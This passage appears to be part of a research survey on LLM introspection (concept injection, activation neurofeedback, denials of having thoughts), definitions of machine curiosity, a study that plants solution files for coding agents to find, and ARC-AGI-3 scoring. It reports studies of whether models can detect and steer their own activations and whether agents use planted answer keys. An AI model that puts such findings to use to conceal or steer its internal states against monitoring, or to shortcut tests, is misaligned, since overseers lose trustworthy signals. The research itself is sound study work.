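| Released model | 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| Released model, refusals removed | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were, so its reports were not evidence that it could detect them. Removing refusals from the released model made it much more likely to report real injections. Macar and colleagues think post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which hides some of what they can detect.

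The researchers traced detection to two stages. Just after the injection, a very large number of features (recurring patterns in the activations) each respond weakly to a push in a particular direction. Together, these features suppress a smaller set of "gate" features in later layers that promote the answer "No". When the researchers reset the top gates to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. But when they also started the model's reply with a claim of detection, the model still named the concept 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% without the reset. Detecting an injection and identifying the concept therefore depend on largely separate mechanisms.

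Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector that, when added to Gemma, raised detection of injected concepts by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, without increasing false alarms. They take this as evidence that the model already had an ability that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. However, the vector was trained on correct answers to the same question used in the test, so the training may have taught some of the skill. Still, the same layers remained the most sensitive to injections, as one would expect if the vector had amplified an existing mechanism.

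Other replications have had mixed results. Macar and colleagues report that Godet found a general shift towards answering "yes" in Mistral-22B, even when the question was whether 1 + 1 = 3. Godet later found detection above chance in a task without yes-or-no answers. Lederman and Mahowald found that open models could detect that something was unusual but often named the wrong concept.

### Learning from neurofeedback

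In neurofeedback, a person watches a live measure of their brain activity, such as a circle that grows and shrinks, and tries to change it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method to language models. They used sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour and averaged the model's activations over each sentence to get a vector h̄. They then measured how far it pointed along a chosen direction w:

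score = w · h̄.

Sentences in one range of scores got the label 0, and those in the other got 1. The model saw up to several hundred labelled sentences, with no explanation of the labels, and had to predict the label of a new one. One direction came from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained to tell moral from immoral sentences using the model's activations. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, ordered from most variation to least.

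Llama-3.1-8B improved with more examples. It did best on the morality direction, less well on the early principal components and worst on the later ones. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than the full space of activations.

They also tested control by telling the model to write a sentence that would fit one of the labels. They measured the effect as

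d = (mean score for label 1 − mean score for label 0) / standard deviation,

so a d of 1 means that the instruction moved the average score by one standard deviation. Control was again strongest for the morality direction and stronger for early components than for late ones.

A reader with no access to the model might produce the same pattern. Anyone who sees that the sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts can label the next sentence or write another one about a kind act. Both tasks are easiest when a direction has a clear meaning, so the small "metacognitive space" could just be the directions that are easy to guess from text.

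*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) removed this clue by making the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100, calculated from its activations, which it had to raise without knowing what it measured. In some conversations a more positive internal representation scored higher, in others a more negative one did, and in the rest the scores were random. In the main example, which used sentences of neutral sentiment, the activations drifted in the positive direction under all three conditions. Across four models and three sets of sentences, the feedback had some statistically significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent.

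This is good evidence against reliable control through conversation alone. It is weaker evidence about whether a model could learn such control in training, since its parameters stay fixed during the conversation, whereas a person's brain changes with practice. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (October 2026) separates choosing a sentence from changing how the model processes it. In one experiment, a different model can write the sentences, which rules out the tested model choosing them by consulting its own activations. The study claims only limited control.

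### Two conditions for introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a "reality check" on this research published in May 2026, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that evidence of introspection must meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, which means the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which means the model must represent something about its own representations, such as the fact that its answer was a guess.

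Privileged access isn't enough for introspection, because everything a language model does depends on its activations. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal representation of the review, but nobody would call this introspection. Singh and colleagues also describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be accurate without monitoring anything in their sense.

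They tested privileged access by repeating the neurofeedback experiment with the moral and immoral labels randomly shuffled before the morality probe was trained. The probe still defined a direction in the activations, and the new labels still described the model's internal state, but those labels no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would get by always giving the more common label.

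Li and colleagues could accept this result, since they claimed that models can report only some directions, and a direction from shuffled labels may not be one of them. A second test is harder for them to answer because it used the first principal component, which they had counted as reportable. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. These classifiers matched or beat the model with the same number of examples, so a high score on the task doesn't require access to later activations.

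They found the same problem in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), by Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues. A prompt contradicts something the model has learned, for example by saying that a man who worked in Paris worked in London. The model must then report, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations favour each answer. On a balanced test, where guessing would give 33%, the models scored between 39% and 47%. Classifiers given only a pair of names, such as "Paris" and "London", scored higher, between 48% and 54%.

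The classifiers had 450 training examples and the models only 30, so the comparison is not a fair test of skill, but it does show that the names alone contain enough information to reach the models' scores. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also changed the activations directly and found that the reports shifted, which they regard as preliminary evidence of monitoring. Singh and colleagues reply that changing the activations may have disturbed an ordinary calculation about the names. They do not claim that every version of the experiment must fail.

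### Injected thoughts and misleading prompts

Concept injection meets the privileged-access condition by design, because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues question what the model detects. In Lindsey's trials, the injection was the only thing that made the model's state unusual, so the model would have given the same answers if it had only detected that something was odd.

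They added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and must bring it up, but nobody changed the model's activations. When the only choices were an injected thought or no injection, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of detecting real injections with few false alarms, but they also reported injections on gaslight trials. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 48.5% of gaslight trials but on only 10.9% of trials with a real injection.

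These false reports may partly reflect obedience. The prompt told the model to mention the concept in every response, and claiming an injected thought gave it a way to do so. A version with three choices reduces this problem, because the model could also name the concept after reporting that somebody had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of this test, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | Model reported nothing | Model reported an injection | Model reported a manipulated prompt |
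|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model detected most of the injections but barely distinguished them from manipulated prompts. When it reported one of the two, it chose injection 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a manipulated prompt, though results varied widely between concepts. With the other wording, Llama's performance was also near chance.

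Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, because researchers outside Anthropic can't edit its activations. They also got their best result for Llama in the main test by injecting at layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey's best result came from injecting about two-thirds of the way through Claude. An injection so close to the input may affect later layers much as a change to the text would, which would make the two kinds of manipulation especially hard to tell apart. Macar and colleagues also got far more detections from Gemma at layer 37 than Singh and colleagues did at layer 8, although the prompts differed too. A three-choice test with injections at the later layers would be more informative.

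### How much the two sides disagree

Researchers who claim that models have limited introspection had already conceded part of this criticism. Lindsey suggested that the model might detect injections with an anomaly-detection mechanism, which could be shallow and narrow. One of his criteria for introspection is that the model internally represents its own state, and he said that he had not demonstrated this directly. The conference version of the neurofeedback paper by Li and colleagues refers only to "a limited degree of metacognition".

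Macar and colleagues, whose study appeared two months before the critique, give the strongest answer on mechanism. For 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts they tested, a vector and its exact opposite both triggered detection. This should not happen if detection depended on a single direction that pushes the model towards "yes", so the model does something more complex than apply one threshold along one line.

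This still leaves the second condition open. A large set of detectors that switches off a default "No" is more elaborate than the rule about activation size, but it could work the same way. Each detector could respond to an unusual pattern without any of them representing that the pattern belongs to the model. Singh and colleagues treat the study as a first step towards the evidence they want. They would be more convinced if the same internal signal responded to many kinds of abnormal processing and the model also used it for other purposes, such as hedging an answer.

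Lindsey's experiment with the inserted word is closer to this second kind of evidence, because the model seems to use its earlier activations to decide whether a word was its own. Singh and colleagues did not retest it. A sceptic could say that the model only checks whether the word is consistent with the activations before it, which does not require it to represent an intention. Lindsey himself proposes a similar mechanism.

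Part of the dispute is therefore about the word "introspection". Lindsey uses it for a functional ability, and there is fairly good evidence that models have an unreliable form of introspection in that sense. Singh and colleagues use the word only when a system represents its own states as its own. They admit that they have no direct test for this, and that even passing their three-choice test would not show that a model does it.

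### Causal evidence and general intelligence

In behavioural tests such as the Delegate Game, the experimenter can only try to correct for surface signs of difficulty. With concept injection, she changes the model's activations on trials she chooses and keeps the text the same, so any reliable difference in the answers must come from inside the model. She also knows the right answer to a question about the model's state, because she put the concept there.

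Liu and colleagues say one practical benefit might be that people could one day ask models about their goals and reasoning instead of analysing their internals. Detecting an injected word is far from explaining goals or reasoning. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 using several internal processes, including one that responded to sums near 92. When asked how it had done the sum, it described steps it had not used.

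The detection score is also a doubtful measure of general capability. Singh and colleagues point out that, by this score, Llama-3.1-70B would be substantially more introspective than the much newer Claude models in Lindsey's study. Removing Gemma's refusals raised its detection rate almost sixfold, but there is no reason to think this improved its reasoning or planning. The score depends partly on how willing a model is to report something odd, which is a propensity rather than a capability.

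Failure would not rule out general intelligence either. Most definitions of AGI measure machines against people, and Singh and colleagues cite 1977 research by Nisbett and Wilson showing that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour. The case for including introspection in a test of general intelligence would be stronger with evidence that models with better access to their own states make fewer uncorrected mistakes on ordinary tasks, where nobody has altered those states.

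## How curiosity has been defined for machines

Researchers can't check curiosity against an answer key as they can a model's confidence, so whether an agent counts as curious depends on the definition. That definition changed as the idea moved from psychology into computing.

### Missing information

In the 1930s and 1940s, many psychologists believed that biological needs such as food, reproduction and avoiding injury drove all behaviour. This view made exploration hard to explain, since even a hungry rat may inspect something new before it eats. *Curiosidad y Exploracion* (1970), the Spanish translation of a 1966 article by the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, defined curiosity as the discomfort of lacking information, which drives an animal to seek that particular information. Berlyne called this search specific exploration. For example, a child might open a drawer because something rattled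 inside. He thought that diversive exploration, in which a bored animal looks for stimulation of any kind, had other causes, and his definition of curiosity excludes it.

Berlyne found that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity all attract exploration. Each depends on how an object compares with something else the observer sees or remembers. In one experiment, he showed people pairs of animal drawings in which one drawing stayed the same and the other kept changing. They spent less and less time looking at the repeated drawing. In other experiments, people looked longer at more complex figures, but only up to a point. The preferred level of complexity also changes with age. He cites a study in which eight-week-old babies preferred a moderately complex chequerboard and 20-week-old babies preferred a much finer one.

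*The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) describes a similar pattern for knowledge. People were most curious about the answer to a trivia question when they had some idea of it but weren't sure. This fits George Loewenstein's theory that curiosity comes from noticing a gap in one's knowledge, and that a little information makes the gap more noticeable.

### A reward for wrong predictions

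In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. In 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward that the program generates itself. The program has a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and the program earns a reward when the prediction is wrong. As the model learns about a place, the reward there shrinks and the program moves on.

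Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write this reward as

r = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ),

where xₜ is what the agent observes at time t, aₜ is its action, and φ turns the next observation into the features that the model predicts. With logarithms to base 2, the reward is in bits. An outcome to which the model gave a probability of one-half earns 1 bit, one with a probability of one-eighth earns 3 bits, and a certainty earns nothing.

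Rewarding an agent for prediction errors has a weakness, because some things stay unpredictable however long the agent studies them. The standard example is a television showing random static, and a fair coin is a simpler one. Even a perfect model can only give heads a probability of one-half, so every flip earns the agent 1 bit of reward and it has no reason to stop watching.

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, therefore redefined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor, and rewarded the improvement instead of the error. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he gives the reward as

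r = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history),

where C is the number of bits needed to encode everything the agent has observed so far. Both models have to encode the same history, or the agent could appear to improve by moving somewhere easier to predict.

Suppose an agent can watch a fair coin or a light that alternates between red and green. Its model at first gives each outcome a probability of one-half but gradually learns the light's pattern. The table shows the model's average error per observation (in bits) on each visit and the improvement since the previous visit.

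| Visit | Coin: error | Coin: improvement | Light: error | Light: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 0 | 1.7 | 1 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error earns more from the coin than from the light on every visit after the first. If it is rewarded for learning progress instead, it earns nothing from the coin and a total of 1 bit per observation from the light, and then has no reason to watch either.

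The agent earns no reward from the coin only because its model already treats the coin as fair. If the model had started by giving heads a probability of 90%, its average error would have been about 1.74 bits. Learning that the coin was fair would have cut this error to 1 bit and earned the agent a one-time reward of 0.74 bits.

A model could also cut its error on past flips to zero by memorising them. Schmidhuber prevents this by setting C to the length of the program that reproduces the history. Storing 100 random flips takes about 100 bits, so memorising them does not shorten the program, whereas a short rule can replace 100 observations of the light.

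In 1991, Schmidhuber tested a simpler version of the learning-progress reward in a world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed rules. The curious program's errors on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than those of a program that explored at random. This comparison with random exploration doesn't show how much better learning progress was than a reward for error.

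### Curious agents in video games

Learning progress is hard to calculate when an agent sees thousands of pixels at a time. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, said that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. They kept the reward for error but changed what the agent had to predict. An agent that predicts every pixel can get stuck watching leaves in the wind, although the leaves don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues trained a network to work out which action the agent had taken from the images before and after it. The network had no reason to represent anything irrelevant to that task, such as the leaves. The reward was the error in predicting the network's features φ:

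r = (η/2) · ‖predicted φ − actual φ‖²,

where η sets the size of the reward. If η is 0.1 and the agent predicts (2, 1) when the actual features are (2, 3), it earns 0.2.

They tested this in a maze from the game *Doom*, where the only external reward was for reaching a goal about 350 steps away. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, and neither did an agent that predicted pixels. The new agent learned to reach it reliably in 66% of runs, probably two of the three they ran for each method. In an easier version of the maze, it learned to reach the goal every time, even with static covering 40% of its view.

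Burda and colleagues removed all external rewards in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. With features like Pathak's, the curious agent scored higher than one acting at random in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, breaking more bricks creates patterns that are harder to predict. Losing returns the agent to the familiar opening screen, so it also earns more curiosity reward by staying alive.

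A high game score is weak evidence of curiosity. Burda and colleagues suggest that a curious agent may score well because designers build games to reward players for seeking out new things. In some games, the curious agent did worse than random play.

They also put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This made learning to reach the goal much slower, although some agents eventually succeeded. In Pathak's experiment, the features could leave out the static because the agent didn't control it. Here the agent's action changed the picture, so the picture was relevant to inferring which action the agent had taken.

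Prediction error remained useful despite this flaw. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) introduced another method based on it, which outperformed Pathak's on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore.

### Five commitments for language-model agents

Agents built on language models differ from these game players because they start with a great deal of knowledge and usually stop learning new parameters before anyone uses them. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote, argue that researchers should call such an agent curious only if it meets certain commitments:

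1. Predict the environment. The agent predicts how the environment will respond to its actions, not just what it will write itself.
2. Update from interaction. Those predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes.
3. Act to learn. The agent chooses actions partly for how much they are likely to improve its predictions.
4. Retain the improvement. What it learns remains available after the observations have left its context window, the text a model can take in at once.
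5. Choose what to investigate. The agent decides for itself what is worth predicting.

The first four definitions apply to curiosity within a task that someone else has set. The fifth applies only to open-ended curiosity, in which the agent also has to find the question.

One example compares two agents studying a new material. The first generates varied hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds each failure to its context. The second, a curious agent, keeps competing hypotheses, works out what each one predicts for every possible experiment, and runs the experiment that would best tell them apart. It then uses the result to update the hypotheses and choose the next experiment.

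Suppose two explanations for why the material cracks are equally likely. If both predict that it will crack when bent, bending it teaches the agent nothing. If a slowly cooled sample has a 90% chance of surviving under one explanation and a 10% chance under the other, testing one removes about 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty on average. The first agent might run either experiment, while the second would test the slowly cooled sample.

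Amayuelas and colleagues say that current language-model agents explore "stochastically". A model with fixed parameters always gives the same next-token probabilities in the same context. Raising the temperature or generating several answers adds variety but doesn't improve the model's predictions about the environment. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted solutions where agents could find them and found that changing the temperature had a negligible effect on how often they investigated.

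However, "stochastically" overstates the role of chance. An agent that always picks the most probable token makes no random choices, but it can still read a file, find an error message and decide to open another file. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this is real exploration, but object that the agent changes what it reads without changing the model that interprets it.

### Whether a fixed model can be curious

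A strong alternative view is that the context window already provides this kind of learning. A model that has seen a light go red, green, red, green can predict red next, so its prediction error has fallen although its parameters haven't changed. Some researchers describe this as implicit Bayesian inference, in which the model uses the evidence in its context to choose among possibilities it learned in training.

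Amayuelas and colleagues agree that in-context learning can meet the first two commitments. They say it doesn't meet the third by itself, because the agent acts to complete its task rather than to improve its predictions. It also fails the fourth, because the improvement disappears when the observations leave the context window. They cite a step towards the third by Elmoznino and colleagues, who trained an agent to choose observations that would improve a fixed model's predictions in context. The method succeeded only when the agent's actions didn't change the environment.

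An agent with fixed parameters may still act to learn. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* using only curiosity, then ran it on the third level without further learning. It travelled an average distance of 319, compared with at most 42 for agents trained from scratch on that level. The exploratory behaviour it had learned in training still worked after its parameters were fixed. A language model might similarly have learned from its training text to choose informative experiments.

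The fourth commitment is also questionable as part of a definition. A person with severe amnesia may examine a strange object with obvious interest and forget it an hour later, but most people would still say she had been curious. Retention has more to do with whether curiosity is useful. A harness can provide some retention by saving notes, which Amayuelas and colleagues allow if the notes improve the agent's predictions and those predictions guide its actions. They cite WorldLLM as a system that meets the first four commitments without changing a language model's parameters. It keeps hypotheses in ordinary language, revises them after each set of observations and looks for situations they predict badly. In WorldLLM, rewarding prediction error worked better than rewarding learning progress, which was difficult to estimate.

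They also consider two replies. The first is that agents with tools already interact with their environments. They answer that interaction is necessary but doesn't guarantee learning. The second is that reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters. They answer that this usually happens before deployment, so it can't help the agent revise a prediction during a task.

A more basic objection is that a test should score what an agent does and ignore how it works, just as people call a child curious without inspecting her brain. Kidd and Hayden similarly recommend that researchers study information-seeking in people and animals without first settling what counts as curiosity. By contrast, Amayuelas and colleagues explicitly define curiosity by how a system computes, not by its behaviour.

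Judging curiosity by behaviour risks counting a robot as curious when it is only programmed to open every drawer. A better behavioural test could expose the robot by using drawers with glass fronts, which it would open even though this revealed nothing new. Other motives are harder to rule out. Kidd and Hayden point out that a child who chooses a risky door over a safe one may be curious or may simply like risk.

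Amayuelas and colleagues concede that when nobody can tell from a system's design whether it meets the commitments, the right conclusion is that its curiosity is undemonstrated, not absent. This applies to what a language model computes within its context, so by their own rule, their general claim that current agents "do not explore curiously" is too strong.

### What a test has to observe

To test for curiosity in Berlyne's sense, an experimenter has to give the agent a specific gap in its knowledge and see whether it tries to fill it. Berlyne did this with blurred pictures. In preliminary results, people who had seen a blurred picture found it more rewarding to see a sharp version of it than a sharp picture of something else. An agent that looked at both sharp pictures equally often would be seeking stimulation rather than the missing information.

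If curiosity means seeking prediction errors, the experimenter also needs the agent's prediction before each action, to check whether it goes where its predictions are worst. An agent that watched coin tosses forever would pass this test, because it could never predict them reliably. If curiosity means seeking learning progress, the experimenter has to measure the agent's error on the same material before and after it explores, and offer it something random, such as coin tosses, alongside something learnable, such as a light that flashes in a pattern. A curious agent should soon leave the coin, and should leave the light once it has learned the pattern.

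Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test for each of their first four commitments. The experimenter scores the agent's predictions against what happens, then checks that they improve more than those of a control agent that didn't see the observations. She offers the agent actions that are equally useful for the task and checks whether it prefers the more informative one. Finally, she clears the context and checks that the improvement remains if the agent keeps its saved notes, but not if she deletes them too.

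They say these tests work without inspecting a system's internals, but the third also requires the preference to disappear when the experimenter switches off the agent's internal reward for learning. To do that, the experimenter must know where the reward is, and with a language model she usually won't. They offer no test for the fifth commitment. To test it, an experimenter would have to let the agent choose its own question and then judge whether the question was worth asking.

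Most existing benchmarks for agents that make discoveries record too little to measure curiosity. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, they mainly score the final result, so an agent that ran the most informative experiment first could get the same score as one that found the answer by luck.

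## Experiments on exploration and curiosity in language-model agents

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues test agents for "environmental curiosity", which they define as the capability to recognise and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant. Their method, which they call solution injection, is to leave a complete solution to the task where the agent will come across it and record what the agent does next.

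### A solution left in plain sight

The researchers used three existing benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has 80 tasks, such as processing data or administering a computer system, that an agent carries out by typing commands. In SWE-Bench Verified, agents fix real software bugs, and in AppWorld, they manage a simulated person's email, notes and calendar. For the first two benchmarks, the researchers put a file called solution.sh in the agent's starting folder. For AppWorld, they added a command to the help text, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

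A run counts as a discovery if the solution appears in something the agent sees. It counts as an interaction if the agent issues a command that mentions the solution, for example to open the file. Each agent tried every task ten times. If c of n attempts at a task include an interaction, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts includes one is

interaction@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

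averaged over all tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An agent that opened the file in four attempts out of ten has an interaction@1 of 0.4 and an interaction@2 of 1 − 15/45, or about 0.67. The same formula gives rates for discovery and for success.

The main comparison covered the open models GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained further on terminal tasks. The table gives the rates for a single attempt.

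| Benchmark | Model | Saw the solution | Interacted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A, trained further | 79.7% | 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Command A, trained further | 93.9% | 14.8% |
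| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A, trained further | 90.8% | 6.3% |

When a solution was available, gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld and from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench. The model was more likely to interact with the solution on some tasks than on others. If every Terminal-Bench attempt had the same 37.1% chance of an interaction, ten attempts would include at least one on 99% of tasks. The actual figure was 82.5%, and on the other 17.5% of tasks the model ignored the file in all ten attempts.

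### What makes an agent look

More reasoning increased the interaction rate on two of the three benchmarks. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its rate on Terminal-Bench from 11.1% to 37.1%. The model also saw the solution more often, but even among runs where it saw the solution, the share with an interaction rose from about 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every setting.

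Giving agents a dedicated file editor in addition to a command line had the opposite effect, reducing interaction on SWE-Bench for both models in both harnesses. In the SWE-agent harness, the rate for gpt-oss-120b roughly halved, from 16.0% to 8.4%. In the Terminus harness, it fell from 17.4% to 11.3% for the same model, but only from 21.5% to 19.0% for a version of Command A trained on software repairs. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor fall back on a learned habit of editing without exploring first.

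They also tried five prompts on Terminal-Bench, each with gpt-oss-120b:

| Instruction added to the basic prompt | Interaction | Success with the solution planted | Success on the original benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 48.5% | 40.0% |
| Explore first | 29.3% | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| Explore first and be curious | 30.1% | 52.6% | 42.4% |
| Explore first and reflect on each result | 30.6% | 53.4% | 42.9% |
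| Explore first and investigate every file | 37.1% | 55.9% | 44.5% |

The prompt that produced the most interaction also did best on the original benchmark, where there was no solution to find. The researchers take this as a sign that environmental curiosity improves performance in general. The prompts rank in the same order in all three columns, but neighbouring prompts differ by only one or two points on the original benchmark, a gap that chance could produce with 800 runs each. Over ten attempts the order changes, and agents given the reflection prompt solve 71.3% of the original tasks at least once, compared with 67.5% for the prompt that produced the most interaction.

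Results with the file editor are also evidence against a general link between curiosity and performance. In SWE-agent, the editor raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate on the original SWE-Bench from 5.8% to 50.8% but halved the model's interaction with planted solutions. An agent with the right tool may have less need to explore.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of Command A Reasoning on either AppWorld tasks alone or a broader mix of terminal tasks. When AppWorld contained planted solutions, the copies trained only on AppWorld succeeded more often in a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but interacted with the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Given ten attempts, the broadly trained copies succeeded more often on both the original and altered versions of AppWorld. Narrow training seems to make a model reliable at one way of solving a task but less likely to find another.

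On Terminal-Bench, the broadly trained copies also interacted with the file more often, in 50.3% of runs compared with 40.8%. The gap arose because the narrowly trained copies came across the file less often. In runs where they had seen it, both groups interacted with it about 63% of the time. On this benchmark, then, narrow training reduced searching but did not change the response to a surprise, which is what the study set out to measure.

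All the fine-tuned copies learned from the shortest successful run that gpt-oss-120b had produced for each task, which would have filtered out most detours. The researchers then tried three ways of training agents to react to surprises, including one in which files disappeared and came back partway through a task, but none increased interaction.

### Incurious, honest or following instructions

Without further evidence, solution injection can't show why an agent leaves the solution unused. Similarly, a student who finds the answer key on her exam desk and doesn't open it may be incurious, but she may also think that opening it would be cheating, or be concentrating so hard on the questions that she doesn't realize what the key is.

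Engländer and colleagues tested whether agents that saw a solution but ignored it had suspected a trap. They used GLM-4.7 to check the agents' reasoning in the three turns after each sighting, and it found no such suspicion. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did not mention the solution in 50.0% of these runs and mentioned it without planning to investigate in 44.6%. On SWE-Bench, it did not mention the solution in 96.8% of such runs.

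The judging model had no category for honesty. If an agent wrote that copying the answer would be wrong, the closest category was a preference for its own approach, which covered at most 4.9% of the ignored solutions for any model and benchmark. An agent may also choose not to copy without writing down why, and this could have happened in the runs with a passing mention.

Changing the file name gave better evidence that the agent wasn't avoiding the solution out of honesty. When the researchers put the solution in a file called README.md, gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate on Terminal-Bench was 37.5%, almost the same as for solution.sh. The name README doesn't suggest an answer key, so the rate should have risen if the agent had been leaving solution.sh alone to avoid cheating. The researchers ran no such check on AppWorld, where the help text described the command openly and agents used it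 least.

Instructions affect the results more than the researchers' interpretation allows for. Their standard prompt for Terminal-Bench, the last one in the table above, tells the agent to investigate every file before it starts, so agents had to open solution.sh to comply. The AppWorld prompt told agents to list the available commands, which is why nearly all of them saw the solution, but not to try commands they didn't need. The SWE-Bench prompt laid out five steps for fixing the fault, none of which involved an unexplained file. Interaction was highest on the one benchmark whose prompt required it. The 23.1% with the basic prompt is therefore a better estimate than the 37.1% in the main results of how often gpt-oss-120b investigates without being told to.

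The failure looks more like a weak propensity than a missing capability, even though the researchers define environmental curiosity as a capability. When they interrupted gpt-oss-120b as it first saw the file and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant, interaction rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. When the task told it to run the file, interaction rose to 95.0%, although only 81.7% of those runs succeeded. The rise to 95.0% is equally consistent with an agent that hadn't noticed the file's relevance and one that was waiting for permission.

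Opening the file was clearly worthwhile. A successful Terminal-Bench run takes about 26 turns, and opening the file takes perhaps one. For an agent that otherwise succeeds 44.5% of the time, even a one-in-ten chance that the file holds a working solution raises the expected success rate by about 5.6 percentage points. But investigation can also do more harm than good. When the researchers encrypted the solution and left a hint about how to decrypt it, the success rate fell to 37.9%, below the rate with no solution.

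The study included none of the leading closed models. More reasoning made gpt-oss-120b follow up more often, so stronger models might do better, but the results from early 2026 don't show whether they do.

### Games without instructions

Leading closed models have taken another test of exploration, the ARC Prize Foundation's interactive benchmark ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and can also undo an action or click on a cell. The player learns from the prompt only that this is a game and the goal is to win, and has to find out what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win.

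The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. For each level it completes, it earns

S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions it took and h is a human baseline. Thinking is free, since only moves that affect the game count. To set the baseline, ARC Prize had ten people try each game for the first time, ranked those who completed a level by their number of actions, and took the upper-median result, such as the third best of five. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would earn 1%.

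Later levels carry more weight because early levels teach the game. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. An agent that completes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as the human baseline, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25%, or 10%. If it had matched the baseline on those levels, it would have scored 40%.

ARC Prize's claim that humans solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. Many games had six or more successes, but the 100% figure is not a typical person's score.

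The score's more important limitation as a measure of exploration is that it combines the actions an agent uses to learn how a game works with those it uses to win. An agent that explores badly but executes well can therefore get the same score as one that explores well but executes badly. The score also penalises some of what most people would call curiosity, because an agent loses points for investigating an interesting object that is irrelevant to the goal. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can explore efficiently when it has to, with the instruction to win as its motive.

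### From half a per cent to saturation

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, using the second-best human as the baseline. The April version of ARC Prize's paper instead uses the upper-median human as the baseline and lists Claude Opus 4.6 first, at 0.50%.

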